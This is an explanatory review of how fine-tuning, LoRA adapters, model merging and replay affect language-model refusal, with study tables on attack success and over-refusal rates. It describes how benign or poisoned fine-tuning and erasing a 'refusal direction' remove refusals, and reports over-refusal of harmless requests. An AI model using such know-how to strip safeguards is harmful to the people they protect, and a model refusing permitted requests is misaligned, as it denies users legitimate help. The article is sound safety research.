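# Whether adapters and model merging keep alignment better than sequential fine-tuning

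## The ways to add a skill, and how loss of safety is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that mostly fill large matrices. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text. They then give it alignment training, in which it learns from sample answers and human ratings to follow instructions and to refuse requests for things like malware or fraud schemes. People often want to add a skill afterwards, such as completing code or summarising German news. They usually do this by fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training on examples of the new skill.

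Fine-tuning a model to add a skill can unintentionally damage its refusals, because the weights that produce them are not isolated from the rest of the model. Each additional skill brings another chance of damage. One proposed remedy is to train every skill as a separate part, such as a small add-on to the weights, a weight difference to blend in later, or an "expert" that a switching component activates when needed. Whether this keeps alignment better than training one model on one skill after another depends a good deal on the procedure, because procedures that sound alike differ in what they do to the original model.

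Nearly all the experiments measure safety behaviour, meaning whether the model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could do both perfectly and still mislead its users, so these results are weak evidence about alignment in the wider sense.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusal

Much of this research goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5. Then they fine-tuned two aligned chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%,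 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another everyday dataset, raised the rates somewhat less, to 12.1% and 23.9%.

In other runs on Llama, larger learning rates and smaller batches, which make training steps bigger and noisier, generally led to a greater loss of safety. Qi and colleagues did not determine the cause. The model may forget its alignment as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may conflict with its habit of refusing. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to 19.7%, which was more than three times the rate before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples did no better (22.1%).

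Newer models show the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), aligned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after ordinary adapter training on school maths problems.

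### One skill after another

In full fine-tuning, training may change every weight of the model. Write θ for all the weights together and Δ for the change. Training looks for the change that minimises

Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δ)

with the sum running over the training examples. In words, it raises the probability that the model produces the sample answers. The sum has no term for refusal. If the examples contain no harmful requests, a change that wrecks refusal and a change that preserves it can score equally well, and nothing steers the training towards the second.

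Sequential fine-tuning repeats this procedure, each time from the weights that the last task left. Starting from an aligned model θ₀:

θ₁ = θ₀ + Δ₁, then θ₂ = θ₁ + Δ₂, and so on

Sequential fine-tuning is the classic setting of continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that trains on a series of datasets, with limited or no access to earlier ones, and aims to keep the total error low across all tasks so far. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which an update that helps with the newest task disrupts the internal representations that older tasks depend on. Refusal is in effect the oldest of these tasks. Developers can counter forgetting with replay, which mixes a small set of earlier or safety examples into the new training data.

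### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a single weight matrix W the new matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, such as 8 or 16, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

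A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 in the original.

That ratio can overstate how constrained the adapter is. The rank limits the adapter to changing the matrix's output in 16 independent directions instead of 4,096, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. Even a rank-1 adapter can outweigh the original matrix if its numbers grow large enough, and if refusal depends on only a few directions, 16 may be enough to disrupt it.

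### When an adapter is modular and when it is not

A developer can keep BA beside the frozen matrix, loading and unloading it as needed, or fold it in by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result. Hu and colleagues present folding as an advantage because the folded model runs as fast as the original. Folding does no harm by itself, but problems start if the developer trains the next adapter on top of the folded weights, because that is sequential fine-tuning with thin matrices. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) uses this set-up. After task k, its model consists of the base weights plus adapters 1 to k, each trained on top of the preceding cumulative model.

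With two skills, the alternatives look like this:

- Folded in turn: W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂, where training found Δ₂ on top of W₀ + Δ₁
- Isolated, then added: W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂, where training found Δ₂ on top of W₀ alone

The final weights have the same form in both cases, which is probably why people confuse the two. But the values in Δ₂ differ, because in the folded version they were trained on a model that the first skill had already altered. Subtracting Δ₁ later leaves Δ₂ on weights it was not trained on, and only new tests can show how the resulting model behaves. The rank limit also loosens as skills are added, since three rank-16 additions can sum to a change of rank 48.

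An experiment that uses LoRA does not necessarily test modularity. Only isolated adapters, each trained separately starting from the original model, are modular.

### Merging the parts

Separate training leaves the developer with several sets of weights and, usually, a wish for one model. Model merging makes one by arithmetic, with no further training. Its basic object is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it, entry by entry:

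τ = θ(after) − θ(before)

The developer then adds the vector back at a chosen strength λ, or adds several at once:

θ(new) = θ(before) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

With a single vector, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0 gives the original. Ilharco and colleagues chose values in between by testing on held-out examples. A LoRA adapter on its own is also a task vector, equal to (α/r)BA for each matrix it modifies and zero elsewhere. The choice of which model to subtract matters for refusal, because subtracting the raw pre-trained model from a fine-tuned chat model gives a vector that contains the alignment training as well as the skill.

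Linear averaging takes the mean of the weights of n fine-tuned models, (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n. If the models all started from the same weights, this equals adding every task vector to those weights at λ = 1/n, so an average of five models contains a fifth of each skill's change. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, also give a weighted form, where the coefficients can differ but must sum to one.

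*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for repairing two kinds of interference. Changes unimportant for one skill dilute changes important for another, and changes with opposite signs cancel. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 20% by default). For each weight, it then picks the sign with the greater total magnitude and averages the remaining values with that sign. If three skills change the same weight by +0.9, +0.5 and −0.2, and all three changes survive trimming, plain averaging gives +0.4, while TIES drops the −0.2 and gives +0.7.

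DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets a random share p of the weight changes from fine-tuning to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change the same. At p = 0.9, the remaining tenth is multiplied by ten. Another method, such as task arithmetic, then merges the resulting vectors. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% or even 99% of the changes from ordinary fine-tuning with little loss of skill. DARE failed, however, on models with much more additional pre-training, whose weights had changed by around 0.03, while changes from fine-tuning are usually within 0.002.

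These merging methods select changes by size, by sign or at random, and none of the criteria involve refusal. A method can therefore preserve skills very well without protecting safety, so a high score on merged skills doesn't show whether safety was preserved.

### Routing and retraining

In the notation of *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026), merging combines the parts with constant coefficients λᵢ, while routing uses coefficients λᵢ(x) that depend on the input x. In the extreme case, one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, so the router picks a single expert. A mixture of experts builds routing into the network, with several parallel blocks in a layer and a router that chooses or weights them. The router itself can go wrong. If it sends a harmful request to the expert least likely to refuse, the good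 behaviour of the others does not help.

Adapters bring a small mathematical wrinkle. Lotfi and colleagues average the A matrices and the B matrices separately. For two adapters with equal coefficients, the resulting change to the weights is, leaving out the scaling constant,

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

and the last two terms belong to neither adapter's training. Averaging the finished products BA gives no such cross terms. "We averaged the adapters" can therefore describe two different models.

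The alternative to these methods is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and train on the old and new data together. Yadav and colleagues note that such joint training is expensive, needs access to all the tasks at once, and requires work to find a good mixture of datasets. In their tests of skill on the language model T5-large, joint training averaged 88.1 points, compared with 76.9 for the best merge. They did not measure refusal, so these results don't show whether it follows the same pattern.

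How to get rid of a skill that turns out badly differs more between the procedures than the formulas suggest:

| Procedure | Training of a new skill starts from | Removing one skill later |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequential fine-tuning | the weights the last skill left | return to the checkpoint before it and redo the later skills |
| LoRA adapters folded in one by one | the weights the last skill left | the same, or subtract it and retest the later skills |
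| Isolated adapters | the original aligned model | unload the adapter |
| Merged task vectors | the original aligned model | merge again without its vector |
| Experts with a router | usually a shared starting model | drop the expert and adjust the router |
| Retraining | an earlier checkpoint, with all the data | retrain without its data |

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. Alignment training left them at (2, 1), and the model refuses harmful requests as long as the second weight is above 0.5. Fine-tuning on a new skill moves the weights to (2.5, 0.2), so the task vector is (0.5, −0.8).

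Adding the whole vector delivers the whole skill and breaks refusal, since 0.2 is below 0.5. Adding half of it gives (2.25, 0.6). The model still refuses, and it has received half of the skill's change. Any λ below 0.625 keeps the second weight above the line. (Half the change need not mean half the performance. The skill could be nearly complete at that point or barely present, and a developer has to test to find out.)

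A second skill has the task vector (0.4, −0.3). Added alone at full strength, it leaves the second weight at 0.7. The first skill alone at half strength leaves that weight at 0.6. The model still refuses in both cases, but adding both skills lowers the weight to 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.3, and refusal is lost. This happens even though each skill passed its test alone, the data was good and nobody made a mistake.

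Trimming by size can make things worse. If a TIES-like rule kept only the entry of the first vector that is larger in magnitude, it would keep −0.8, and the result would be (2, 0.2). The model would lose both refusal and the other half of the skill's change.

Refusal in a real model depends on more than one number, but much of its sensitivity to weight changes is concentrated in a few directions. Guo and colleagues measured, block by block, how sharply a model's answers react to small changes in its weights. The most sensitive direction in each block accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they counted for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. An unlucky update could therefore disable refusal while leaving general knowledge mostly intact.

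### The argument for separate parts

The strongest argument for modularity is that the original model stays recoverable. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the adapter's update, BA, restores the frozen weights, after which a developer can add a different adapter. Developers who train sequentially can save checkpoints, but going back to one discards every skill added since, whereas unloading an isolated adapter discards only one. Adapters also need less storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus adapters, compared with about 35 terabytes as full copies.

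Then there is the size of the updates. An isolated part has moved away from the aligned model by one skill's worth of training, while a sequence keeps adding to the distance. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why distance matters when two models merge. Let ℓ be the loss, a measure of error, and L a constant for how abruptly its slope can change. Then

ℓ(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − average of ℓ(θ₁) and ℓ(θ₂) ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

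Halving the distance between the models cuts the worst case to a quarter. But the bound gives limited assurance about safety because it compares the merged model with the average of its parents. If one parent refuses reliably and the other has stopped refusing, a merged model that refuses half the time is well within the bound.

A developer who keeps each skill in a separate part can test that part before using it and replace it without changing the rest. Sequential training makes the cause of a safety loss harder to identify. If refusal collapses after the fourth skill, the fourth dataset may be at fault, or the first three may have already weakened refusal almost to the point of collapse.

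One of the two assumptions behind these methods is that the updates do not interfere with each other or with refusal. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) identifies weight disentanglement as the condition for task arithmetic to work. Roughly, this means that different directions in weight space control different behaviours, so a developer can adjust each independently. There is some evidence of this for skills. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different image tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles to each other), with the largest exceptions among similar tasks. Adding two of their vectors kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%, so interference was small for pairs and grew as more vectors were added. But vectors at right angles to each other can still all weaken refusal, and skill scores would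 not show it.

The other assumption is that a component that behaves well alone will behave the same way when combined with others. The second skill in the two-weight example already violates this assumption. Isolated adapters loaded one at a time come closest to satisfying it, because the model in use is the one the developer tested. Merging loses this advantage because it creates new weights that no earlier test covered.

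### Three measures

The standard measure of lost safety is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = harmful requests the model complies with ÷ harmful requests tested

A lower attack success rate (ASR) means a safer model. The term comes from research on tricking models, but the "attack" here is usually a plain request. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, for example, use 240 direct requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, and a second language model labels each answer as harmful or safe. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst grade out of five. A judge with two labels may use a different threshold, so a 16% ASR in one experiment is not directly comparable to 16% in another. Small samples also make the measurement less precise. With 240 requests, a measured ASR of 10% has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points either way.

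The over-refusal rate covers the opposite mistake:

Over-refusal rate = harmless requests the model refuses ÷ harmless requests tested

The harmless requests in these tests look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and "What's the best way to gut a fish?", along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), fully refused 38% of the harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7B model refused hardly any, but it complied with even the most unsafe requests. A test needs both lists, because each of these models would have looked excellent on one of them alone.

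The third measure is the task score, which shows whether the model learned the new skill and kept the old ones. How it is calculated depends on the task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use the share of correct answers for science questions, similarity to the true code for code completion, and word overlap with a reference text for summaries.

Leaving out any one of the three measures can make a useless model look best. A model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, and a model that complies with everything has the reverse. Setting λ to zero keeps all the original refusals but adds no skill, which only the task score will show. The worst case is a model so damaged that it produces gibberish. Gibberish is neither harmful help nor a refusal, so both safety measures come out near zero. Qi and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this. More passes over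 the Alpaca data did not always raise the harmfulness rate, and they suspected that overfitting had made the models worse at answering harmful requests too.

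## Three tasks trained in a row: how much safety is lost, and what replay restores

The most detailed evidence on sequential training comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who trained one adapter at a time and merged each into the model before training the next. They taught the instruction-tuned versions of two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, three skills: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each skill had 5,000 ordinary training examples and its own rank-16 adapter. They ran all six orders on both models and tested refusal after every step with their 240 HarmBench requests.

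Before any of this training, Mistral complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests and Llama with 5.8%. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after each task.

| Order of training | Mistral, after task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Llama, after task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code, summaries, questions | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| questions, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
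| summaries, code, questions | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| code, questions, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| summaries, questions, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| questions, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Mean | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

Every task order left the model less safe than the original. On average, the ASR rose by 16.6 points on Mistral and 27.7 on Llama. In a smaller check on a third model, Gemma-2-9B, the mean ASR rose less, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

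The models largely kept their skills. By the end of training, scores on the first two tasks had fallen from their peaks by no more than 2.3 points on average, so a developer who tested only skills would not have noticed the loss of safety.

Over-refusal also fell. On 500 requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, Llama's refusals dropped from 72.4% to 12.3% and Mistral's from 13.0% to 4.0%. The training therefore made both models less likely to refuse requests in general, and some of the caution Llama lost was excessive and would not be missed by users.

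### The last task matters most

Final ASR depended heavily on which task came last. Llama averaged 47.7% in the two orders that ended with science questions, about 31% when summaries came last and 22.1% when code did. Mistral's averages ranked the same way (75.4%, about 68% and 62.5%), and did so again in a repeat with a different random seed.

Training on science questions did more damage to Llama's refusals when two earlier tasks had already weakened them. As the first task, science questions raised ASR by 4.6 points, from 5.8% to 10.4%. As the last task, they raised it by 12.9 points in one order and 21.7 in the other.

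The results for code were even stranger. Training on code first raised Llama's ASR from 5.8% to 30.4%, the worst result for any single task on that model, but training on it last lowered the ASR in all four cases, by as much as 15 points on Mistral. That drop doesn't necessarily mean the models went back to refusing, since muddled, unhelpful replies also count as safe.

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) had already found order effects in a simpler setting. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, they trained Llama-2-7B on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders. In all nine pairs they tried, the model forgot more of the safety task when it came first than of the capability task when that came first. In one pair, training on school science questions second lowered accuracy on a social-bias test by 43.5 points, while the reverse order lowered the science score by one point.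 These safety tasks mostly involved classifying statements or picking an answer, so they provide little direct evidence about refusal.

Some datasets may do more damage partly because their answers are short. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ranked the examples in Dolly by gradient size, meaning how strongly each one would change the aligned model's weights. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples at a time. Training on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients raised the model's ASR from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples near the middle of the range. In an audit of the dataset, the high-gradient examples had answers averaging only 11.5 tokens, and many were classification or closed questions. Aligned chat models tend to write long answers, so training on a short one produces a large gradient.

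This may partly explain why question-answering reduced safety so much at the end of the sequence, but nobody has tested the link. It also doesn't explain why the same questions did so little harm to Llama at the start.

Safety also falls when the tasks aren't varied. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split the code dataset into three parts and trained on them one after another, which raised the ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. The single code task in the table used the same total number of examples and scheduled training steps, and raised the ASR by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. Splitting the same amount of training into three folded adapters therefore looks much worse on Mistral and slightly better on Llama. Each result comes from a single run, which is too few to tell whether folding itself does harm.

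### What separate adapters would have lost

The experiment did not test isolated adapters, but an adapter trained first is equivalent to one because it starts from the original model. The "after task 1" columns therefore show how three separate adapters, loaded one at a time, would have affected refusal.

| | Original model | Mean of three single adapters | Mean after all three in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
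| Mistral | 52.1% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama | 5.8% | 23.2% | 33.5% |

On this estimate, using a separate adapter for each task avoids about a quarter of the safety loss on Mistral and a little over a third on Llama. On average, the separate adapters are safer than the model trained on the tasks in sequence, but clearly less safe than the model they started from. Most of the loss had happened by the end of the first task, and separate adapters cannot prevent that part.

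The estimate is inferred from the table, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado do not report it themselves. It rests on three adapters per model and one random seed. The 4.4-point gap on Mistral is small compared with the spread between orders (57.9% to 76.2%), so it could easily shrink or grow with other tasks. The gap of about ten points on Llama is more convincing but has the same weakness.

The comparison also favors isolation because each adapter covers only one skill, while the model at the end of the sequence has all three. To get the same coverage, a developer has to switch adapters for each request. If users can choose the adapter, someone with a harmful request can pick the weakest, so the average across adapters may be the wrong number to look at. On Mistral the weakest is the summary adapter, at 68.3%, which is practically the same as the sequence's mean. On Llama it is the code adapter,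 at 30.4%.

With a lucky task order, sequential training can even be safer than training a separate adapter for each task. The Mistral model that learned questions, then summaries, then code ended at 57.9%, lower than any of the three single adapters.

### Two ways to replay

So far the sequential models had no protection at all. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado went on to add replay, and they separated two things that it can do. They set aside 500 safety examples from a public dataset called WildJailbreak: 350 harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. They kept only prompts that the original model already handled correctly. During every task they mixed all 500 into the 5,000 task examples, and trained on

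L = CE(f(X), Y) + β · CE(f(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α · MSE(f(Xᵣ), Zᵣ)

Here f is the model being trained, X and Y are the task's prompts and answers, and Xᵣ and Yᵣ are the replayed prompts and their supplied answers. CE is the cross-entropy, −log p of the sample answer averaged over its tokens, so the first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

The β term trains the model on the supplied refusals and helpful answers. The α term trains it to match the original model's logits on the replayed examples, whether or not the original model was right. Logits are the raw scores that a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. Zᵣ holds the original model's logits, and MSE is the mean squared difference between those and the current model's. Matching another model's logits is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs.

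Suppose the original model gives a refusal a 70% chance on some prompt. The β term keeps rewarding the model as that chance rises towards 100%, while the α term is zero when the scores match the original model's and penalises changes in either direction.

Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training. These are the averages over three of the six orders, in percent:

| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Mistral: over-refusal, XSTest | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Llama: over-refusal, XSTest |
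|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Supplied answers (β = 1) | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Matching the original (α = 1) | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Training on supplied answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, even on Mistral, which had originally complied with half of them. But after this training, Mistral also refused two-thirds of the hard harmless requests. The original Llama already refused most of the hard set, so the increase in its refusals is clearer on XSTest, where refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

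Distilling from the original model kept the ASR slightly below its starting value on both models and barely changed over-refusal. This is a good outcome for Llama, but Mistral still complies with almost half of harmful requests, so whether distillation counts as a success depends on how safe the original model was.

Using both signals gave results in between on Mistral. It also made task order nearly irrelevant. Across all six orders, Mistral ended between 6.2% and 8.8%, and Llama never went above 2.1%. Task scores stayed about the same in all versions, so the extra refusals don't show up in those scores.

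Replay also added a few training steps and changed the batches, which could have affected the results. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado therefore ran the replay procedure with both safety terms switched off. The mean ASR differed from that of ordinary sequential training by at most 3.3 points, so replay's effect comes from the safety terms. They did not test replay against people who actively search for ways around the refusals.

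### Why replayed refusals spread to harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for the over-refusal. It tracks how much a training step on one prompt changes the model's answer to another, and finds a particularly strong influence between toxic prompts and prompts that merely look toxic. A training step that teaches a model to refuse a question about killing a person therefore also makes it more likely to refuse a question about killing a computer process.

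If that is right, more harmless examples should help, and some evidence suggests they do. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts on Mistral in two task orders. Refusals on the hard set fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, but the ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second.

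The choice of harmless examples may matter more than their number. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests for political persuasion while still answering legitimate ones. When the training data included pairs of prompts from either side of that line, the model wrongly refused 3% to 8% of legitimate requests near it, compared with as many as 49% without the pairs. This was one topic on one model, but it suggests that Mistral's 66.4% isn't an inevitable result of replay.

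### The fair rival to modular training

These results set a stronger baseline for modular methods. The isolated adapters look somewhat safer than plain sequential training, but much less safe than sequential training plus 500 replayed examples (64.3% against 1.0% on Mistral, and 23.2% against 1.2% on Llama). Anyone who objects to the over-refusal can use distillation alone, which is still safer than the isolated adapters (46.7% on Mistral and 4.9% on Llama).

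The buffer adds only a tenth to each task's training data. It comes from a public dataset, so a developer doesn't need the original alignment data.

A developer could also use replay when training isolated adapters. That would probably remove much of the loss from the first task, and the adapters would remain removable. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado do not report a comparison with replay on both sides, which would settle whether the modular method is better. Until someone does, studies in which a modular method beats unprotected sequential training show only that it is better than the weakest form of sequential training.

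### One task after alignment: Unforgotten Safety

Distillation looks far better when the original model is safe. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) controlled the original model's safety by aligning it themselves. They trained the raw pre-trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Then they trained it on one further task with a rank-8 adapter, as a company might when fine-tuning its model on data uploaded by customers.

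The experiments compared ordinary fine-tuning with six continual-learning methods. The attack success rate (ASR) here is an average over three sets of harmful requests, with another language model judging the responses.

| Method | ASR after school maths | ASR after film-review sentiment | ASR after Python code | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8 |
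| Matching stored scores on safety prompts (DER) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0 |
| Replaying refusals with an added unlearning step (Refresh) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0 |
| Removing updates that conflict with safety examples (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6 |
| Penalising changes to important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8 |
| Matching internal states on the task's own prompts (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4 |
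| Merging the aligned and fine-tuned models (MagMax) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8 |

The top row shows that keeping each skill in its own adapter would not have kept the maths model safe. A model trained on only one task after alignment is what a developer would get from an isolated adapter. The maths adapter complied with two-thirds of harmful requests, though the sentiment adapter was fairly safe.

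Merging with MagMax reduced the safety loss, but much less than the three methods that used stored safety examples during training. For each weight, MagMax keeps either the change from alignment or the change measured after the further task, whichever is larger. The fine-tuned model here started from the aligned one, so the result does not show how well merging works for independently trained models.

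The replay budget was 5% of the task data, or 250 examples for maths. In a harder test, Alssum and colleagues replaced a tenth of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. The ASR then reached 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on maths, but matching stored scores held it at 2.3%, or 3.5% with just 50 safety examples. Of two methods designed to protect safety, Lisa, which alternates between safety and task training, did about as well at 1.8%, and SafeInstr, which mixes in safety examples, did somewhat worse at 5.8%.

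Over-refusal rose here too, but less than on Mistral with supplied answers. In the test with poisoned maths data, the score-matching model refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Matching internal states on the task's own prompts needed no safety examples, and the resulting model refused only 3.0%. But when the harmful share of the data doubled to 20%, that method's ASR jumped to 55.6%, while score matching's stayed at 3.5%.

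### Longer sequences: SafeAnchor

A customer may come back with new data more than three times. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in sequence, then extended the sequence to finance and general science. Each domain had 5,000 examples and its own round of rank-16 adapter training, and they repeated everything with five random seeds.

They measured safety with a score out of 100, where higher is better, instead of the ASR. The score averages three percentages: refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and freedom from bias on the BBQ benchmark.

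| Method | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential adapters | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Mixing 10% safety data into each task | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor works by finding the directions in weight space that matter most for safe answers and keeping new training out of them. It measures how strongly small changes to the adapter would affect the model's probability of giving 500 sample safe answers. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of that sensitivity. If the columns of V are those directions and g is the change that the task asks for, the method uses

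g′ = g − VVᵀg

which removes the part of g that points along them. In the earlier two-weight example, refusal depended on the second weight alone, so V would be (0, 1). The harmful update (0.5, −0.8) would become (0.5, 0), and the model would keep both its refusals and the first half of the update.

In practice the method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the safety examples, another use of distillation. After each domain it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and runs 200 steps of replay if refusals have dropped by more than 5%. Replay was triggered after only 3 of 15 domain trainings in the three-domain runs. The projection raised the score after three domains from 43.6 to 82.4, and the penalty and replay added another 2.8 points. The average score on the new domains was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for plain training.

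After training on three domains, the other baselines scored in between. The best of them, which removes the parts of each update that conflict with safety, scored 67.4. A method that projects the finished adapter onto safer directions scored 61.3.

These results favour isolation more than those of the six-order experiment, where the first task did most of the damage on Llama-3 and Mistral. Here the losses grew with each of the first three domains, from 13.1 points to 16.8 and then 17.9. An isolated medical adapter would have stayed at 78.3, while the sequence fell to 43.6. The benefit of isolation therefore depends on whether most of the damage comes from the first task or accumulates over later ones.

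They also disagree about the effect of training order. Guo, Wu and Yiu tried all six orders of the first three domains, and plain training ended between 40.5 and 44.9, a spread about as large as the variation between random seeds.

The ranking of the methods may well be right, but the individual safety scores are hard to interpret. Even with perfect refusals and no bias, an average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74.2. Bach and colleagues measured between about 38% and 50% on TruthfulQA for newer models after fine-tuning. The two studies may have scored the benchmark differently, but the gap is large. In the analysis of when replay starts, Guo, Wu and Yiu also use 91.4 as the original model's *refusal* rate, although it is supposed to be the average of three measures. None of the three measures counts refusals of harmless requests, so the score can't show whether SafeAnchor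 increases them as replay does.

The evidence conflicts on O-LoRA, a method between sequential and modular training. It trains adapters in sequence but forces each new one to be at right angles to the earlier ones. On SafeAnchor's tasks it barely helped, scoring 48.7 against 43.6 for plain training. Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in a row and found a much larger benefit. Averaged over the four stages, O-LoRA cut the ASR from 36.7% to 16.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 23.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.8% on Qwen3-4B. However, Qwen2.5 scored lower on skill with O-LoRA (55.7 against 59.1), and the results varied widely from stage to stage.

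Updates at right angles to each other can still all weaken refusal, so there is no obvious reason to expect O-LoRA to protect it reliably. SafeAnchor protects refusal directly, which may be why it did so much better in its own tests.

### Staying close to the original refusal direction

Protecting the parts of a model that produce refusal seems sensible, and researchers can look for such parts in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as well as in its weights. The usual method is to average the activations at one layer over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, and subtract:

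r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This difference is called the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues earlier found that erasing it nearly eliminates refusal in many open models. If fine-tuning rotates the direction, that could explain the loss of safety.

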